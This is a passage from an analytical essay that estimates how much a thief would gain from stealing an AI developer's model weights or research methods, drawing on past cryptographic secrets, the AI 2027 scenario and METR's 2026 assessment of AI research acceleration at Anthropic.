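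None of these figures measures how long a secret lasts. A patent is public from the start, and its value falls because competitors invent alternatives or customers want something newer. Company research includes both secrets and published work. The estimates also concern the owner's profits, which can fall even when the knowledge is just as useful.

Figures from other industries help show whether a stolen method would lose its exclusivity or become obsolete first. Suppose AI methods lose 40% of their value a year, the rate for the computer industry, and rivals learn them after a year, as in Mansfield's survey. When the secret gets out, the method still has 60% of its original value, but the thief no longer has any advantage over what it would have known anyway. Under these assumptions, rediscovery or leakage would end most thefts' usefulness before obsolescence did. Obsolescence would have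 to be several times faster than in the computer industry to reverse this.

Some methods could lose their value that fast. The earlier estimate that the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year implies a 67% annual loss, but for an old model rather than the method that produced it. An average rate also hides the difference between a lasting idea like the transformer and settings that a new design soon makes useless. A company deciding what to guard needs to know which kind of method it has.

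### The secrets that nobody found

All these cases are biased toward short-lived secrets. Outsiders can tell how long a secret lasted only after somebody reveals or rediscovers it, so methods that are still secret don't appear in the record. Suppose competitors find five of a company's ten secret methods after six months and the other five after four years. Someone who studies the company after one year will see only the first five and conclude that its secrets last six months, when the average is 27 months.

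Some secrets in cryptography came to light only decades later. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method in 1973 that three other researchers independently published in 1977 as RSA. The British government did not reveal his work until 1997. Researchers at IBM knew by 1974 about a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and agreed with the American government to keep it quiet. Academics published it around 1990. The two methods stayed secret for about 4 and 16 years, and someone surveying the field in 1985 would not have known that either secret had existed.

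Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers now look for better ways to train AI models. Most AI secrets should therefore stay exclusive for less time than those two cryptographic secrets did. But the two cases show that a field can look open to outsiders while somebody is years ahead on a particular point, and AI companies have had strong reasons to publish less since about 2023. The few months between o1 and R1 are a poor guide to how long a secret typically lasts, because o1 was a famous product and competitors could tell from its existence what to look for.

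Court records of thefts have a similar bias. They contain many failures like Ding's because thieves who are caught early have little time to benefit, and successful thieves may never come to court. The Stasi archive largely avoids this bias because it covers everything the agency's informants sent in from 1970 to 1989, including what nobody in the West noticed at the time. But Glitz and Meyersson say it survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only through luck, and no comparable archive exists for AI. The published cases are therefore more useful as a lower limit on how long methods can stay exclusive than as an average.

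### One theft and a continuing leak

The Stasi received new information every year, so its record shows the value of a continuing leak rather than a single theft. The difference is large if a thief would otherwise learn each method after a fixed delay. Under that assumption, the threefold gain from a single theft in the simple model's main example shrinks to zero within a year, but a thief who keeps stealing also gets the developer's newer methods.

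The table applies this to three years of threefold annual algorithmic progress. The last column is the average multiplier over that period (a geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply).

| How often the thief copies the methods | Multiplier just after a theft | Multiplier just before the next theft | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once only | 3 | no further theft | 1.2 |
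| Every 12 months | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Every 6 months | 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Every 3 months | 3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Continuously | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A theft that soon follows another adds less than the first. The first gives the thief a year's worth of secret methods, but a second three months later adds only the three months' worth developed since. Stealing every year instead of just once therefore helps the thief a good deal, but constant access adds little over four thefts a year. A developer that discovers a leak after two years should still close it quickly, because the methods already stolen will soon be worth much less than those the thief would take next.

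The calculation leaves out other advantages of a continuing leak. If a thief's first attempt to use a method fails, the thief can find out what went wrong. It can also learn which methods the developer has since abandoned and avoid building on them. A single stolen recipe provides neither kind of information, and the thief may not be able to tell a temporary workaround from an important discovery. Ding's collection had the same weakness. When he downloaded the files in December 2023, the newest were about eight months old and the oldest about 19 months.

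A thief can also come to depend on the leak. If it cuts back its own research because stolen methods keep arriving, as East Germany tended to do, it will be worse off when they stop. In the simple model's main example, a thief whose own research fell from half of its yearly progress to a fifth would keep its remaining advantage for only 15 months after the leak closed, instead of two years.

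## When the stolen model can do AI research

Stolen weights soon fall behind newer models, but a thief who uses them for AI research keeps whatever methods they help to find. The more the stolen model speeds up research, the less it matters that it falls behind. AI models already speed up research at the companies that build them, although estimates of how much vary widely.

### Lasting methods from a temporary advantage

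Research uplift, written *u* here, is the factor by which using an AI model speeds up its user's own AI research. Suppose a thief needs *T* months before its own models match the stolen one. With the stolen model's help, it makes *u* × *T* months of its normal progress in that time, so the theft moves its research forward by

(*u* − 1) × *T* months

After that the stolen copy is no longer any use to the thief, but the extra methods are.

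If *T* is six months, a model with an uplift of 1.2 produces 7.2 months of normal progress, a gain of 1.2 months. With an uplift of 5, it produces 30 months of normal progress, a gain of 24 months. The table also shows an intermediate case and gives each gain as a multiple of compute, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Research uplift at the developer | Normal progress made in six months | Gain from the theft | Gain as a multiple of compute | Gain for a thief with a fifth of the chips |
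|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.2 months | 1.2 months | 1.1 | 0.3 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 1.7 | 1.5 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 24 months | 9 | 7.8 months |

The last column is much lower because a thief needs chips to run the model and to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

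rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI models, and research compute is what they use for experiments. If research compute stays the same, making research five times as fast takes about 19 times as much labour, or one human research team plus AI models doing the work of nearly 18 more. A thief with a human team of the same size but a fifth of the chips could run only a fifth as many copies of the model, which would do the work of about 3.5 teams. Its total labour would be 4.5 times what it was before, and its research would go 2.3 times as fast as before, rather than five times. With a fiftieth of the chips, the thief would gain only about one extra month of progress over six months.

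Running the model also takes chips away from experiments. By the same formula, a thief who moves a fifth of its research chips to running the model loses about 10% of its progress to slower experiments. If the uplift is only 1.2, moving a third of the chips cancels the whole benefit.

A thief also gains less if it already has a good model. Suppose a free model makes its research 1.6 times as fast and the stolen one makes it twice as fast. Over six months, the theft adds the equivalent of 2.4 months of unaided progress, compared with 6 months if the thief had no model. A thief who can buy access to the same model gains even less, so faster research is mainly a reason to steal a model that its developer hasn't released.

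A large uplift also means that the thief stops needing the stolen model sooner. In the simple model's main example, the thief takes 12 months to match the stolen weights without any uplift. With an uplift of 5 on its methods, it takes 4.6 months, and by then its methods are 18 months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. With an uplift of 1.2, it takes 11 months, and its methods are only about two months ahead.

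A thief who uses the stolen model for AI research may spend much of the time rediscovering methods the developer already knows. The thief might have learned those methods anyway, in which case the gain from rediscovering them fades as it does for stolen methods. A thief near the frontier is more likely to find something nobody else has.

### Asking the model how its developer works

A thief might also learn the developer's existing methods by questioning a stolen model. Banerjee mentions that the model could have learned them from internal documents or through online learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. If the developer's researchers used such a model, it could pick up some of what they know. The reader who doubted that internal documents would be in the training data also thought prompting might not draw out the secrets, even from a copy taken before post-training.

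A company that uses its models for research has a reason to train them on its own code, because this makes them better assistants. It could instead keep its code and documents in a separate database and give the model only what it needs for each task. Someone who stole just the weights would then get none of the code or documents.

Even a small amount of text from a stolen model could be useful. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) treats the most important secrets from a month of research as 10 kilobytes of text, or about 1,700 words. But extracting that text accurately could be difficult. Models reproduce a passage more reliably if it appeared many times in training, and they can output plausible but false details when they haven't memorized the real ones, so a thief might need experiments to find out whether a recipe was real. Unless the model kept learning after its main training, it would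 also contain nothing about later discoveries.

### Stolen automated researchers

Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased "GPT-8" that speeds up its research fivefold. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research just as much, and he thinks this would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

Aschenbrenner had described a more extreme case in Situational Awareness. He worries most that a model able to automate AI research will be stolen just before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

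If both sides had the same model, the developer's lead would shrink in calendar time but wouldn't disappear. Suppose the thief's methods are a year behind and the model makes each side's research five times as fast. The thief still has to make a year's worth of normal progress to reach the developer's present position, but this now takes 2.4 months. Because both sides speed up equally, the gap stays at one year of normal progress. Without the theft, the developer would make 30 months of normal progress in the next six months while the thief made six, and the gap would grow to three years.

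To overtake the developer, the thief would also need more chips or a better use for them, or the developer would have to slow down. Aschenbrenner thinks China might build more data centres than the United States and be less cautious. He also worries about a shorter lead even if the thief never overtakes the developer. He thinks a lead of one or two years gives a developer a reasonable amount of time to make a very powerful system safe, while a lead of one or two months gives it none. On the figures above, a theft would cut a one-year lead to close to one or two months.

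### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail the theft of a model that can do AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-2, a model that triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and keeps it for internal research. In February 2027, China steals the weights and gives them to its leading developer, DeepCent. *Security Forecast*, a supplement, explains the assumptions behind the theft. It describes its forecasts as highly uncertain, and they are best read as structured judgement.

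The supplement gives each company's "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is the research uplift from its own best models, counting progress in algorithms only.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 |

DeepCent's multiplier more than doubles within four months, but relative to OpenBrain's it rises only from three-quarters to four-fifths. It then falls to two-fifths by August and a fifth by December. Even in a scenario where AI speeds up research enormously, the stolen model keeps DeepCent close for only a few months, because OpenBrain soon has better models. Some of the later gap comes from sabotage, which Dean assumes will slow DeepCent by 40% by December.

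Dean assumes that, without the theft, DeepCent would have stayed about six months behind OpenBrain's best internal models. Epoch AI measured a similar lag for open-weight models in 2026, but its measurement excluded unreleased models, so a thief might have gained more than Dean assumed.

#### One month of secrets

Dean applies RAND's five security levels separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of preventing a certain class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it must keep the same class of attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain reaches level 3 for weights but only level 2 for secrets by December 2026, and its security is again higher for weights than for secrets in August 2027.

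The one-month window leaves out the company's earlier discoveries, which could still be useful to a thief who doesn't have them. The window makes sense if the thief has been stealing secrets continuously, as the scenario assumes, because the thief would then lack only the newest ones.

A month's secrets also become much more valuable over the forecast. At threefold yearly progress and a multiplier near 1, a month of research cuts the compute needed for a given result by about 10%. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 25, a month brings more than two years of normal progress and cuts the compute needed about tenfold. Leaking the same amount of text would therefore give away far more in August 2027 than in December 2024.

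#### When to steal, and whether to do it twice

In the scenario, China's leaders consider stealing an earlier model, Agent-1, in 2026. They expect OpenBrain to notice and tighten its security, so they may have only one chance. Agent-1 makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. If each stayed useful for six months, Agent-1 would give China 3 extra months of progress and Agent-2 would give it 12. Waiting for Agent-2 would be better unless the chance of a successful theft fell by more than three-quarters in the meantime. This estimate doesn't account for China falling further behind while it waits, or for the possibility that its own models are already nearly as good as Agent-1.

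The thieves do not go back for Agent-3 or Agent-4. One of the scenario's authors later called this a toss-up. After the first theft, OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another one harder and slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so the author thought a second theft would not be worth it.

The argument is convincing if the theft takes several months to prepare, because by then the thief would nearly have matched the model it planned to steal. The short lag alone is a weaker reason. At OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, two to three months of research equal four to six years of normal progress. A thief might value that highly, even if it could expect to make the same progress itself by November.

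Dean's forecasts draw partly on polls at two security workshops, one with 27 participants and the other with about ten. At the larger workshop, 21 participants agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The published questions covered the chances of theft, spying and sabotage, and how quickly companies could improve their security. They didn't cover how much a stolen model would speed up the thief's research or for how long, so the forecasters estimated those figures themselves.

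### How much AI speeds up research now

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that the model does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work met that description.

The share of work a model leads doesn't measure how much the model speeds up research. If the tasks it leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the company would work at most 1.35 times as fast, not counting any help the model gives with the other 74%. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that when other work holds up research, a large increase in code can mean a much smaller increase in progress. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions behind that analysis.

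In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. The intern claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements and does not include an estimate of how much faster its research has become.

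#### METR's estimate

Anthropic's published estimates of its speed-up rose quickly that autumn. In September the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. That month, in the description published with its Opus 5.5 model, it estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It later estimated a factor of 1.7 in the description for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

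The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal surveys, figures on training compute and staffing, and test scores for released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models.

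Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

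METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half. If AI models make researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which then produce some of the progress. METR's point about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use separate compute.

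The disagreement matters more to a thief than to Anthropic, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model's labour but not the extra chips Anthropic uses to test its ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the stolen weights would provide less than half of the acceleration.

METR's doubling refers to total progress, while research uplift covers only progress in methods. If better methods normally account for about half of all progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and training compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, the uplift is about 2.6. On Tadepalli's view it is below 2. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's uplift is 2 in December 2026 and passes 2.6 about a month later. METR's estimate therefore puts Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario, which fits Zvi's description of the company as several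 months ahead. Tadepalli's estimate suggests that Anthropic was roughly on schedule.

With an uplift of 2 to 2.6, a thief with Anthropic's resources would gain 6 to 10 months of progress in methods from a stolen model that stayed useful for six months. A thief with as many researchers but a fifth of the chips would gain about 1.5 to 2.6 months, or less if it already used a good free model. These figures are speculative, but they are closer to the middle row of the earlier table than to Banerjee's fivefold case.

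#### Self-reports and incentives

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before. Infobae says METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if research labour had grown 12-fold, Greenblatt's formula would give only about a fourfold speed-up if compute for experiments stayed the same.

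METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May. Among other problems, the sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Developers can feel faster than they are, and they can't easily judge what they would have achieved without the tool.

Companies also have reasons to report high or low figures. A company that seems to be improving rapidly may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report. But evidence of rapid acceleration can trigger stricter requirements under a company's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating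 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

KSL also reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it access to their models. METR's assessment is therefore more independent than the companies' own figures, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

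#### What a thief would still lack

Anthropic told METR that it wanted those cuts to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the information is worth stealing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that explaining exactly what was behind the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap". If he is right, part of Anthropic's uplift comes from knowing how to use its models for research, which a thief would not get from the weights. A thief would therefore gain more from taking both the weights and that knowledge than from taking either alone.

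A thief would also be unable to run the model at the company's scale. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as ordinary users do. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident. That finding applies to a company with Anthropic's chips, and a shortage of chips could hold a thief back from the first day.

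A stolen research model also falls behind sooner when the developer's research speeds up. METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A thief who took Model 2 when it was finished would have been two models behind Anthropic by the end of October. Model 2 could still have helped the thief's research, especially if the public had no model as good, but Anthropic's researchers would have had better models to help them.
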